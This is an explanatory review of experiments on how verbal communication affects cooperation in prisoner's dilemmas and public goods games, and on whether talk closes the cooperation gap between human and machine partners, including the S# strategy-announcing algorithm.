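# Verbal communication and cooperation between people and machines in social dilemmas

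## Social dilemmas and cheap talk

In a social dilemma, each person earns more by acting selfishly, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does. Fishing crews who share a stock face one, as do colleagues who share the credit for joint work. Economists and psychologists have studied these dilemmas for decades using small games played for money. One of their more consistent findings is that players cooperate more when they can talk to each other, even if nothing binds them to what they say.

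More recently, experimenters have put machine partners into these games, with a robot, an algorithm or a chatbot making the other player's choices. One question is whether talking with a machine raises the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which a participant cooperates. A separate question is whether it closes the gap, which is the cooperation rate with a human partner minus the rate with a machine partner in the same game. A message that adds ten percentage points with both kinds of partner raises cooperation but leaves the gap unchanged.

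### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player social dilemma in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator earns S. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each member decides how many of their tokens to put into a common pot, which pays out equally to everyone regardless of who contributed. Suppose four people hold 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of them. A member who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so each does better by keeping it, although the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four contribute everything, they end with 32 each, compared with 20 each if they all keep everything.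 But a free rider who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

In a one-shot game the players meet once, while in a repeated game the same partners play round after round, so a player's choice in one round can affect how the partner behaves later. Experimenters often let chance end a repeated game, with a fixed probability of another round after each one. If selfish players know which round is last, they will defect in it and expect their partners to do the same. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A random ending prevents this reasoning because the players never know in advance which round will be the last.

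Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, not binding, and impossible for the receiver to verify when they arrive. For example, "I will cooperate if you do" is cheap talk, but a deposit that the sender loses by defecting is not.

### One example, once and repeated

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) reports a large chat experiment with the payoffs below. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) later used the same payoffs with a chatbot as the partner. Each cell shows the row player's points.

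| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect | 37 | 17 |

In the one-shot game, defecting earns more on average whatever a player believes about the partner. If the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 30p on average and defecting earns 37p + 17(1 − p), or 17 + 20p. The difference is 17 − 10p, which is 17 points if the partner is sure to defect and 7 points if the partner is sure to cooperate.

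A message that only changes p therefore doesn't affect the choice of a player who cares only about points. Such a player would also have little reason to believe the message. Getting the partner to cooperate is worth 30 points to a sender who plans to cooperate and 20 to one who plans to defect, so both will claim to be cooperators. To increase cooperation, a message must change what the player wants or feels bound to do, or reach someone whose dislike of exploiting a cooperator already outweighs a gain of 7 points.

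Now suppose the game continues with probability 80% after every round, so it lasts five rounds on average. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects, a strategy called grim trigger. Always cooperating with this partner earns an average of 30 × 5 = 150. Always defecting earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, for an average of 37 + 17 × 4 = 105.

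If the partner instead always defects, a player who cooperates at first and defects once the partner has defected earns 0 + 17 × 4 = 68, compared with 17 × 5 = 85 for defecting from the start.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Open with cooperation, punish defection | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Cooperating gains 45 points if the partner plays grim trigger and loses 17 otherwise. If q is the chance of grim trigger, cooperating is the better choice when 45q is larger than 17(1 − q), that is, when q exceeds 17/62, or about 27%. A player who puts the chance at 20% defects. If a few friendly sentences raise that estimate to 35%, the same player cooperates, though their preferences haven't changed.

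Repetition also changes the sender's incentives. A sender whose partner believes the promise earns more by breaking it in the one-shot game (37 against 30), but more by keeping it in the repeated game (150 against 105). A committed defector also gains from being trusted (105 rather than 85), so the listener still has reason to doubt a promise. Talk therefore helps only if enough speakers mean what they say or see that keeping their word is in their interest. Repetition turns the dilemma into a problem of coordinating on the good outcome, and two players who both expect defection will keep defecting, because that earns each of them 85 rather than 68.

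The 27% threshold depends on the details of the game. With a continuation probability below 35%, cooperation would not be worthwhile even for a player certain that the partner plays grim trigger. Dvorak and Fehrler also added noise to their experiment, so that one signal in ten showed the wrong choice, and payoffs depended on the signal. This noise raises the threshold to 40% if both players can see afterwards what the other really chose, and to 76% or 77% if they cannot. The calculation is greatly simplified because it allows for only two types of partner, but it has some predictive value. Dvorak and Fehrler note that in earlier experiments without noise, people cooperated more where the threshold was lower.

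### Four accounts of why talk works

The simplest account is that talk coordinates expectations. Both players would like the 150 but hold back for fear of the 0, and a plain proposal to cooperate every time makes each confident enough to do so. This doesn't depend on the sender's inner life, so a machine's message should work as well as a person's if the receiver expects the machine to act on it. A machine that always does what it announced should become more convincing with experience. On this account, talk should have no effect in a one-shot game between people who care only about points, or in a repeated game where cooperating would not earn a player more points however confident they were that the other would cooperate. Talk should close the gap between cooperation with people and with machines if the gap exists because people can't predict what a machine will do, but not if they can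 predict it and don't mind exploiting a machine.

Talk also lets people make commitments. Anwar and Georgalos cite early work by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, in which group discussion of the dilemma sharply reduced defection, and later work by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, which attributed this largely to commitments people made in discussion and then kept. With machines, the effect of a promise depends on why people trust and keep promises. Someone who trusts human promises because a person would feel guilty about breaking them has no such reason to trust a machine's, and must instead judge what its programming is likely to make it do. If people keep their own promises to avoid letting somebody down, a promise to a machine should bind them only weakly, so promises should raise cooperation less with machines than with people and widen the gap between the two. If they keep promises because they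 dislike contradicting themselves, promises should raise cooperation about equally with both. In either case a promise, unlike a forecast, can work in a one-shot game. The best-known promise experiments, by Charness and Dufwenberg, used a related setting, the trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains the effect of communication on cooperation through social norms. *I Cannot Cheat On You After We Talk*, an essay on communication in the prisoner's dilemma, contrasts her view with the one social psychologists had favoured. On a norm account, people already hold rules about fair dealing but do not always have them in mind, and discussion reminds them of the rule and shows that others expect them to follow it. The reminder need not come from anyone with a stake in the game, so a machine or a poster could deliver it. Whether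 it increases cooperation with a machine partner depends on whom people think the rule covers. People who think fairness is owed to anyone in the game should cooperate more with both machines and humans, leaving the gap between the two unchanged. People who think it is owed only to other people will not apply the rule to a robot, and the gap may widen.

Social psychologists' older explanation was empathy. Talking to someone builds trust because it makes the other participant seem like a person rather than a number on a screen. Of the four accounts, this one gives the most reason to expect that talk will help machines. People already see a human partner as a person but not a machine, so conversation should help the machine more and narrow the gap in cooperation between the two. How a partner talks should also matter more than what it says, so a voice or a joke should build trust in a way that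 a bare "I will cooperate" cannot. However, Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that a reply that makes people feel heard loses some of its effect once they learn that an AI wrote it. Anwar and Georgalos cite this result as a reason to doubt that conversation with a chatbot necessarily helps.

These accounts are compatible. *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, a literature review, treats talk as interacting with group identity, social norms and trust. A sentence such as "let's both cooperate, I promise" can signal what the speaker will do, commit them to it and invoke a norm. Researchers distinguish these mechanisms mainly by limiting messages to a fixed phrase or a single button, and by changing who sends them.

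### How much talk adds between people

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that pure self-interest usually fails to explain people's choices. The chance to communicate significantly raised cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with communication than without (d = 1.01). By the usual conversion, that is like cooperation rising from 40% to 80% in a single yes-or-no choice. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46), and communication helped more in larger groups.

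*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) is the largest collection so far, with 2,340 cooperation rates from 229,528 participants in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Of the nine structural features examined, sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. Across 191 effects from 76 studies that varied communication directly, the pooled effect was d = 0.46 (95% CI 0.34 to 0.59), roughly equivalent to cooperation rising from 40% to 60%. The effect of punishment was d = 0.60. Tests for publication bias in the communication studies were not significant.

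The drop in the estimated effect from 1.01 to 0.46 probably reflects a different mix of studies more than a weakening of the effect. Balliet's overall average is close to his figure for face-to-face communication, while his figure for written communication matches the newer estimate. For machines that type or choose from a list of phrases, 0.46 is the better benchmark.

*Institutions and Cooperation* reports that the effect in a new study would be expected to fall between −0.69 and 1.62, so it would not be very surprising if a new experiment found that talk lowers cooperation. Comparing across studies, Jin and colleagues also found clearly more cooperation when both sides could send messages than when only one could, and no detectable difference between one-way messages and silence. The interval around the second comparison is wide, and the studies differ in many other respects. The finding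 is still relevant to machine partners, because many of them in experiments send messages to participants who cannot reply.

Dvorak and Fehrler found that letting people chat freely can greatly increase cooperation. Their 458 participants, at the University of Konstanz, each played seven repeated games, each with a new partner. Some could not communicate, some had a two-minute open chat before the first round, and some had that chat plus another 40 seconds before every later round. When players could see their partner's true choices, the opening chat raised the cooperation rate by 53 percentage points, and by 66 points in the last three games, once people had learned the setting. When players saw only noisy signals of those choices, it raised the rate by 39 points if they could also see the signal their partner received, and by 44 if they could not.

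The players' behaviour fits the coordination account well. In the last three games, more than nine in ten players who had been able to chat opened with cooperation. Without chat, and with choices visible, Dvorak and Fehrler's model of the players' strategies classed 42% of participants as always defecting; with an opening chat, it classed none that way. Players with chat also forgave more readily. Dvorak and Fehrler had two assistants sort the messages and found that people used the chat mainly to share information and coordinate. They chose an open chat to avoid pushing people towards one use of talk, but this design does not isolate coordination, because a player who agrees to a plan has usually also given their word.

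The effect of one conversation can wear off. When players could not see their partner's true choices, cooperation after a single opening chat fell by 31 to 35 points over eleven rounds. With a chat before each round, it fell by 8 points in one version and by less than 1 in the other. When choices were visible, cooperation after a single chat fell by only 10 points. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), the published version, treat an opening chat as sufficient where players can see what their partner did, and repeated talk as important where they cannot. Balliet found no significant difference between talk before a game and talk during it, but timing seems to matter when there are misunderstandings to clear up.

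Messages can also do harm. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), 312 participants in Nottingham played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and the computer had a 1/8 chance of flipping each player's choice. In the communication groups, players also had to pick one of two messages, "I chose A" or "I chose B", on the same screen as the choice itself. A message could not influence the partner's choice in that round, so players could only use it to explain a bad result and affect later rounds.

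The experiment used two sets of payoffs. In both, a player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 4 points in the high-return game or 3 in the low-return game. Messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% in the high-return game, and overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. In the low-return game, first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28% with messages, and overall cooperation from 25% to 21%. Most participants reported their intentions honestly, but lies were more common in the low-return game.

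The threshold calculation helps explain the contrast between the games. With these payoffs and errors, a player in the high-return game must see at least about a 57% chance that their partner is playing grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile. That is a demanding threshold, but honest messages can help people reach it. In the low-return game, no degree of confidence makes cooperation worthwhile, so "I chose A" after a bad round gives a partner little reason to cooperate. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that such messages may have made players more suspicious of one another. The published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), keeps the conclusion that cheap talk promotes cooperation in repeated games only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

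That conclusion seems at odds with the meta-analysis. Jin and colleagues use an index, (R − P)/(T − S), that is lower when interests conflict more sharply. It is 0.35 for the payoffs in the worked example, 0.33 for Arechar's high-return game and 0.20 for the low-return one. Across 79 effects from 37 studies, communication helped more where the index was lower, the reverse of the Nottingham result. In a related analysis that kept only studies with real partners, the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The two results may differ because they concern different kinds of talk. A discussion can produce promises and a sense of obligation, which matter most where self-interest gives people the least reason to cooperate, whereas a choice between two buttons can do little more than convey information. If so, the scripted signals that many machines send should follow Arechar's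 pattern, but free conversation need not.

Letting people commit to what they say does not always help cooperation. In the experiment in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication failed to bring about efficient play, and some reduced it. Cooperation fell when participants could publicly commit to an action, which is no longer cheap talk.

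Nearly all of these figures are for people who were talking to other people, or thought they were. Only 153 of the 2,340 cooperation rates that Jin and colleagues collected came from studies in which participants imagined their partner or played against a computer.

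## The gap in cooperation between human and machine partners

To judge whether talking closes the gap, we need to know how large it is without communication. Researchers often call this gap the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a recurrent finding. In individual experiments it ranges from undetectable to about 40 percentage points, depending partly on the game, the participants' country and what happens to the machine's winnings.

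### Distrust or exploitation

Someone may defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see no harm in exploiting it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to tell these motives apart. They recruited participants from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played a game once without communicating and predicted what their partner would do. The partner was either an anonymous person or an AI agent whose choices imitated those of people in the same game.

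In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI, a gap of 13 points. Expectations differed less, with 59% expecting a human partner to cooperate and 52% expecting the AI to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. Among those who expected defection, the published counts give almost the same rate of cooperation for both partners (17% with a human, 16% with the AI). Most of the gap therefore came from people who expected the AI to cooperate but defected anyway.

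These figures show how much reassurance alone could raise cooperation. Suppose a message convinced every player that the partner would cooperate, and those newly convinced then behaved like the players who already believed it. Cooperation would rise from 36% to 54% with the AI and from 49% to 71% with a human, widening the gap from 13 points to 17. This assumption is generous, because people who plan to cooperate may be more likely to expect it of others, but it shows why a coordinating message need not narrow the gap between AI and human partners.

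The 13-point gap is not very secure. It is significant on the one-sided test that Karpus and colleagues used (p = 0.028) but would narrowly miss significance on a two-sided one. Their trust game gives much stronger evidence, because the second player already knows what the first has done. The first player can stop the game, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision on. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. The equal split was chosen by 75% of second players when a human had passed the decision on, and by 34% when an AI had. First players, who had a selfish reason to pass the decision on if they expected a fair response, did so about equally often with humans and AIs (74% and 78%).

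Karpus and colleagues also designed a longer game in which a partner who cooperated took a risk with nothing extra to gain, so cooperating could only be a kindness. Of the players who received this kindness, 43% returned it when the partner was human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything for themselves reported less guilt when the partner was an AI. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too, and cooperation rates were 86% with a human and 80% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that people simply want to beat the machine, because defecting in that game would have left them ahead of their partner but earning less than they would by cooperating.

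Distrust seems to play a larger part in another experiment. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the money. Where the use of AI was visible, the other player chose separately for the case in which a person decided and the case in which ChatGPT did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated with a person and 49% with ChatGPT. Players wrote short justifications for their choices, but no partner read them, so the partners did not communicate verbally.

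Afterwards, participants rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), although ChatGPT cooperated every time. People also did worse with it in a pure coordination game, where two players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list. With a human partner 69% picked the most popular answer, and with ChatGPT 60% did. Neither player can exploit the other in that game, so the drop more likely reflects trouble guessing what the AI would pick. Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation, but they don't claim to have established it. If they are right, a machine that announces its choice might narrow the gap.

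Willingness to exploit machines also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. The Japanese participants cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans, and felt the same about exploiting a cooperative partner of either kind. The researchers had expected people in Japan to exploit AI agents too, though perhaps less. The two samples were recruited from different online labour markets at different times, so something other than culture might explain the difference.

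### Who receives the machine's earnings

A human partner takes home whatever they earn, but it is not obvious what a machine's points are worth, or to whom. In the previous section's example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 7 points, and the partner loses 30. If someone receives the partner's points as money, that loss is a reason to cooperate. If nobody does, the loss harms no one, and the one-shot game is hardly a social dilemma. In the repeated game, players still have a selfish reason to cooperate, whether or not anyone receives the machine's points.

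von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, went through the instructions of 160 behavioural studies to see what experimenters had told people about this. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about the machine's earnings. Fourteen told participants that the machine itself earned the money, and five that nobody did. Only nine passed the money to a person, who was an uninvolved recipient in seven cases and the programmer in two.

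They then compared all of these arrangements with a human partner in their own experiment with 1,198 people. The experiment used two games that separate generosity from strategy. In the dictator game, one person chooses between two divisions of money and the other has no say. In the reciprocity game, the partner first decides whether to leave that choice to the participant. The figures below are rates of generous choices, not cooperation rates, because neither game is a prisoner's dilemma.

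| Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| The human partner | 30% |
| An uninvolved person, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| Participants learn nothing about it | 14% |
| The machine | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |

Cooperation was about 6 points lower with a machine that earned money for a person than with a human partner, and 17 to 21 points lower with a machine that earned for nobody. More than half of the gap in the usual comparison, between a human and a machine that earns for nobody, thus has to do with whether a person receives the money. Estimates of the participants' preferences follow the same pattern. Participants who were ahead of their partner would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by a pound, about 31 pence for a machine that earned for a person, and next to nothing for a machine that didn't.

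Saying nothing about who received the machine's earnings had almost the same effect as saying that the machine kept them. This was partly because people assumed what suited them. Among participants who had played under these instructions, 42% believed that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of a separate group of 150 people who read the same instructions without playing. Most experiments with machine partners therefore leave participants free to believe whatever makes selfishness easiest. Adding a talking machine to such a design may also change that belief, for instance if the machine mentions what "we" could both earn.

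The gap can persist even when a real person receives the machine's earnings. The 7-point gap with ChatGPT arose although a participant received ChatGPT's earnings. In four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game, though an institution may seem a less deserving recipient than a person. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain in which an artificial agent acted on behalf of a human. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the likelihood of cooperation did not depend on whether the partner was human. In a repeated game with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated less with the agent than with a human and were more likely to defect while expecting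 it to cooperate.

### Disclosure in repeated games

The Spanish result conflicts with the usual reading of the literature. Anwar and Georgalos describe the machine penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication. Repetition could shrink the gap because players can learn that a machine reliably returns cooperation, but they can also learn that it keeps cooperating after they defect.

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's identity from the effect of people's beliefs about it. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot, and about half received false information about which it was. The bot ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes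 prolonged defection. The article describes the players' choices but no messages between them, so the experiment belongs with those without verbal communication.

Players cooperated in 46% of choices when their partner was actually a bot and in 41% when it was a person, whatever they had been led to believe. The difference grew over time because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. But over the game as a whole, people cooperated less with a partner they thought was a bot. Disclosing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. The effect of the label was too small to detect in the first round but became clear in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. This pattern fits a reluctance to reward or forgive a bot better than a general refusal to try cooperating.

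Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to close the gap by telling another 190 players that, according to the data, people are better off if they treat the bot as a human. This made essentially no difference. The message came from the experimenters and appealed only to self-interest, so it gave players no reason to feel obliged to the bot. It also didn't tell them what the bot would do next. The bot's algorithm, S++, keeps a running figure for the payoff it expects and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that figure falls. The figure fell further when players knew they were facing a bot, so in a long game part of the gap may come from the bot's reaction to people's reluctance to cooperate.

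In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds with a programmed partner described as either a bot or a person. The partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat (copying the other player's last move). In the first of two experiments, the odds of cooperating were about two thirds lower when the partner was labelled a bot, with its strategy held constant. The gap grew over the rounds when the partner always cooperated, perhaps because people learned that they could exploit it safely. When the partner always defected, the gap reversed, and by the seventh round people cooperated more with the bot than with the supposed person. Harrell and Traeger suggest that players may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may accept behaviour from a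 bot that they would resent in a person.

Participants then played with a new partner who really was human. Those who had faced a supposed bot cooperated less with this person too, even after allowing for their own earlier choices. Comparing talking bots with talking humans only during the first partnership could therefore miss some of the lost cooperation.

Being unsure whether a partner is a machine affects people's behaviour much less than knowing that it is. In one version of the ChatGPT experiment, players did not know whether a person or the AI would decide. They behaved as they did towards humans, although they expected many others to delegate the decision to ChatGPT. Written messages can reduce this uncertainty. Judges who saw only the decisions generally could not tell ChatGPT's from a person's, but they did better than chance in four of the five games once they could also read the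 written justifications. A message meant to win cooperation may therefore also reveal that a machine wrote it.

### A machine among people

The clearest evidence against a gap comes from groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people play ten rounds of a public goods game with a programmed player, which they introduced as either human or AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every member. Players could not communicate and saw only the group's total. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI.

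Among the 236 participants, the average contribution differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions. Because an imprecise estimate could miss a real difference, Mutzner and colleagues ran an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out differences larger than 5 tokens, a margin they chose. The 90% interval for the difference, from −3.75 to 2.95, lay within that margin. They had not announced the test beforehand. It also treats participants as independent, although three people in each group reacted to the same totals, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

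The more serious limit is the design of the game. Contributions barely changed with the fourth player's behaviour, even between a player that gave everything every round and one that gave nothing. If people could not pick out its behaviour from the total, labelling it as human or machine could have had little effect. Two of each participant's three partners were also human, so anyone who held back tokens was withholding them from people. Mutzner and colleagues accept these limits, which is why they call the equivalence "bounded". They note that Makovi and colleagues did find a machine penalty in groups whose members believed that all their partners were machines.

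*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) found no significant overall difference in cooperation with human and AI partners. Its 402 participants played a two-player prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given a gender. People often cooperate less with machines when they can't talk to them, but not always, so an experiment testing whether talk closes the gap also has to measure the gap without talk under the same conditions.

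### What closing the gap means

Suppose an experiment has four conditions, in which the partner is either a human or a machine and either speaks or stays silent. The cooperation rates below are invented.

| Outcome | Human, silent | Human, speaking | Machine, silent | Machine, speaking | Gap, silent | Gap, speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk adds the same with both | 50% | 70% | 35% | 55% | 15 | 15 |
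| Talk adds more with the machine | 50% | 70% | 35% | 65% | 15 | 5 |
| Talk closes the gap | 50% | 70% | 35% | 70% | 15 | 0 |
| Talk adds more with the human | 50% | 70% | 35% | 45% | 15 | 25 |

Talk raises cooperation with the machine in every row, but the gap ends up anywhere between 0 and 25 points. The quantity that separates the rows is the interaction effect, which is what talk adds with a machine minus what it adds with a human:

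(machine speaking − machine silent) − (human speaking − human silent)

The interaction effect is 0 in the top row and 10, 15 and −10 in the rows below. It always equals the gap without talk minus the gap with talk, so talk closes the gap only if the effect is as large as the gap without talk.

A common mistake is to conclude that talk removes the gap because the gap is statistically significant without talk but not with it. For example, an experiment might have 100 people per cell, each making one choice. Without talk, 50% cooperate with humans and 35% with machines, a significant gap of 15 points (p is about 0.03). With talk, 70% cooperate with humans and 60% with machines, a gap of 10 points that is not significant (p is about 0.14). The gap shrank by only 5 points, and the 95% interval around that change runs from −14 to 24, so the data are also compatible with talk having widened the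 gap by as much as 14 points.

The same caution applies to single comparisons that are not significant. The 6-point gap in the stag hunt was not significant, but an interval calculated from the published counts runs from about −5 to 16 points, which includes the gap in the prisoner's dilemma. Interaction effects are especially hard to estimate precisely. The average effect of talk compares one half of the participants with the other half, while the interaction effect is the difference between two differences, each based on only half of the participants. Its margin of error is therefore twice as large, and estimating it as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people.

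Whether talk narrows the gap can depend on whether cooperation is measured in percentages or odds. Suppose talk raises cooperation from 80% to 90% with humans and from 40% to 60% with machines. The gap falls from 40 points to 30, but the odds of cooperation rise by the same factor, 2.25, with both partners (from 4 to 9 with humans and from 0.67 to 1.5 with machines). Many of these experiments use logistic regression, which works in odds and would show no interaction between talk and partner type here. Percentages are the relevant scale because the gap is a difference in cooperation rates, but the gap can shrink simply because people already cooperate with humans so often that talk can add little.

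The two speaking cells must also contain the same message. If people write their own messages while the machine sends a fixed sentence, any difference in cooperation could come from either the speaker or the wording. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues avoided a similar problem with choices by varying the partner's label separately from its behaviour. An experimenter can do the same with messages by sending identical text under both labels, though this loses some realism because people do not usually talk like a script.

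A study needs all four cells to measure the interaction effect. If it has only machine partners, it can show that talk raises cooperation but cannot measure the gap. If everyone can speak, it can measure the remaining gap but not whether talk changed it. Leaving out the speaking human is the most misleading omission. In the top row of the table, the speaking machine reaches 55% and the silent human 50%, so talk seems to eliminate the machine penalty, although the gap between partners who both speak is still 15 points. The chatbot experiment by Anwar and Georgalos lacks one of the four cells, while an experiment in Milan with a humanoid robot has them all.

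## Machines that announce their strategy

Before language models, machine partners in these games sent only messages their designers had written. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes one such program, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which is built on S++, the silent algorithm from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' disclosure experiment. S# relies heavily on strategy signals, in which the sender states what it will do or how it will respond to the other player's choice. Its phrases come from a fixed list, whereas the chatbot partner in Anwar and Georgalos converses freely. The results in this section date from 2015 to 2020.

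### How S# chooses a strategy and describes it

Before a game starts, S++ computes a set of complete strategies from the payoffs, and during the game it follows one of them for a few rounds at a time. The version that people played against had 13 strategies. Five were trigger strategies, which offered the partner a deal and punished any departure from it, and five more made the same offers without the punishment. The remaining three included one that learned the best reply to the partner's behaviour and a cautious one that maximised the payoff it could guarantee itself.

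The deals differ in how they split the gains. Crandall and colleagues illustrate them with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In one deal, both cooperate every time and earn 3 each. Another favors the program by alternating mutual cooperation with rounds in which only the program defects, so the program averages 4 points and the partner 1.5. If the partner breaks a deal, the program punishes it until it is worse off than if it had kept the deal. A partner who defects from the fair deal gains 2 points and then loses at least 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough.

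To choose among the strategies, S++ keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each strategy's potential, meaning the highest payoff it can expect to bring.
2. Shortlist the strategies whose potential is at least α.
3. Follow one strategy from the shortlist for m rounds, usually keeping the current one if it has met the target.
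4. Move α towards R, the average payoff from those rounds, using the formula new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose α starts at 4 and each update moves it a fifth of the way towards the recent payoff. Only the greedy one of the two deals above qualifies at first. If the partner refuses it and both sides defect, the program earns 1 a round, and α falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92. The fair deal, worth 3, now qualifies too. S++ therefore tends to try bullying before fairness. If α falls much further, strategies that accept mutual defection also qualify.

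Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms, and it was the only one to do well on every measure and at every game length. It did much less well with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, it reached mutual cooperation with them in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) add in the preprint, *Cooperating with Machines*, that people cooperated with S++ about as often as with each other.

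S# adds speech by giving each strategy its own state machine, in which events in the game move the program from one state to the next and can trigger a phrase. With a trigger strategy, S# opens by proposing a deal and threatening to punish any departure from it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner breaks the deal, S# complains, and if the partner has profited, it announces a punishment and gloats while carrying it out. It then declares forgiveness and repeats the offer. The phrases refer to fairness, punishment and forgiveness, so the same system works in many games. Only the proposals need adapting. They name the choices in simple games and use general terms such as "Let's cooperate" in complicated ones.

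S# also uses the partner's proposals to narrow its choice of strategy. It keeps only the shortlisted strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal, or the full shortlist if none fit. In the example, a proposal that both players always cooperate has no effect while α is 4, because the payoff from the fair deal is too low. Once α is below 3, the same proposal rules out the strategies that don't fit it, which saves rounds of trial and error. To avoid exploitation, S# takes less notice of partners who break their own proposals. It also tends to stop talking when a partner keeps ignoring its offers.

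These messages are cheap talk, but they are usually accurate because S# generates them from the strategy it is currently following. A proposal combined with a threat of punishment is therefore evidence that the partner is playing a trigger strategy. In the first worked example, believing this made cooperation worthwhile.

### People and S# with and without messages

In the last of three user studies, 66 volunteers played repeated games with each other and with S#, through a computer interface that hid who the partner was. In some conditions, both players could send messages before each round, and neither saw the other's until both had sent theirs. According to the preprint, people had to choose from the same 19 phrases as S#.

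Only one of the three games was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, Chicken, a player facing a defector does better to give way, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, the Alternator Game, the players do best by taking turns receiving the larger payoff. Crandall and colleagues therefore define mutual cooperation as the game's Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in this solution.

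Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. Across the three games, messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. People who exchanged messages gave S# and human partners similar ratings for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. They also thought S# was human about as often as they thought a human partner was. S# sent more threats and hateful remarks than people did, and less praise.

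The experiment tested human and machine partners both with and without messages, so it could measure whether messages narrow the gap between them. But the gap was small, since S# did about as well as a human partner even without messages. Participants also did not know when they were facing a machine, so the drop in cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured after disclosure could not arise. The study therefore shows that a program's strategy and phrases can work as well as a person's when people are not told which they are facing. It did not test how people respond to the same phrases from a partner they know is a program.

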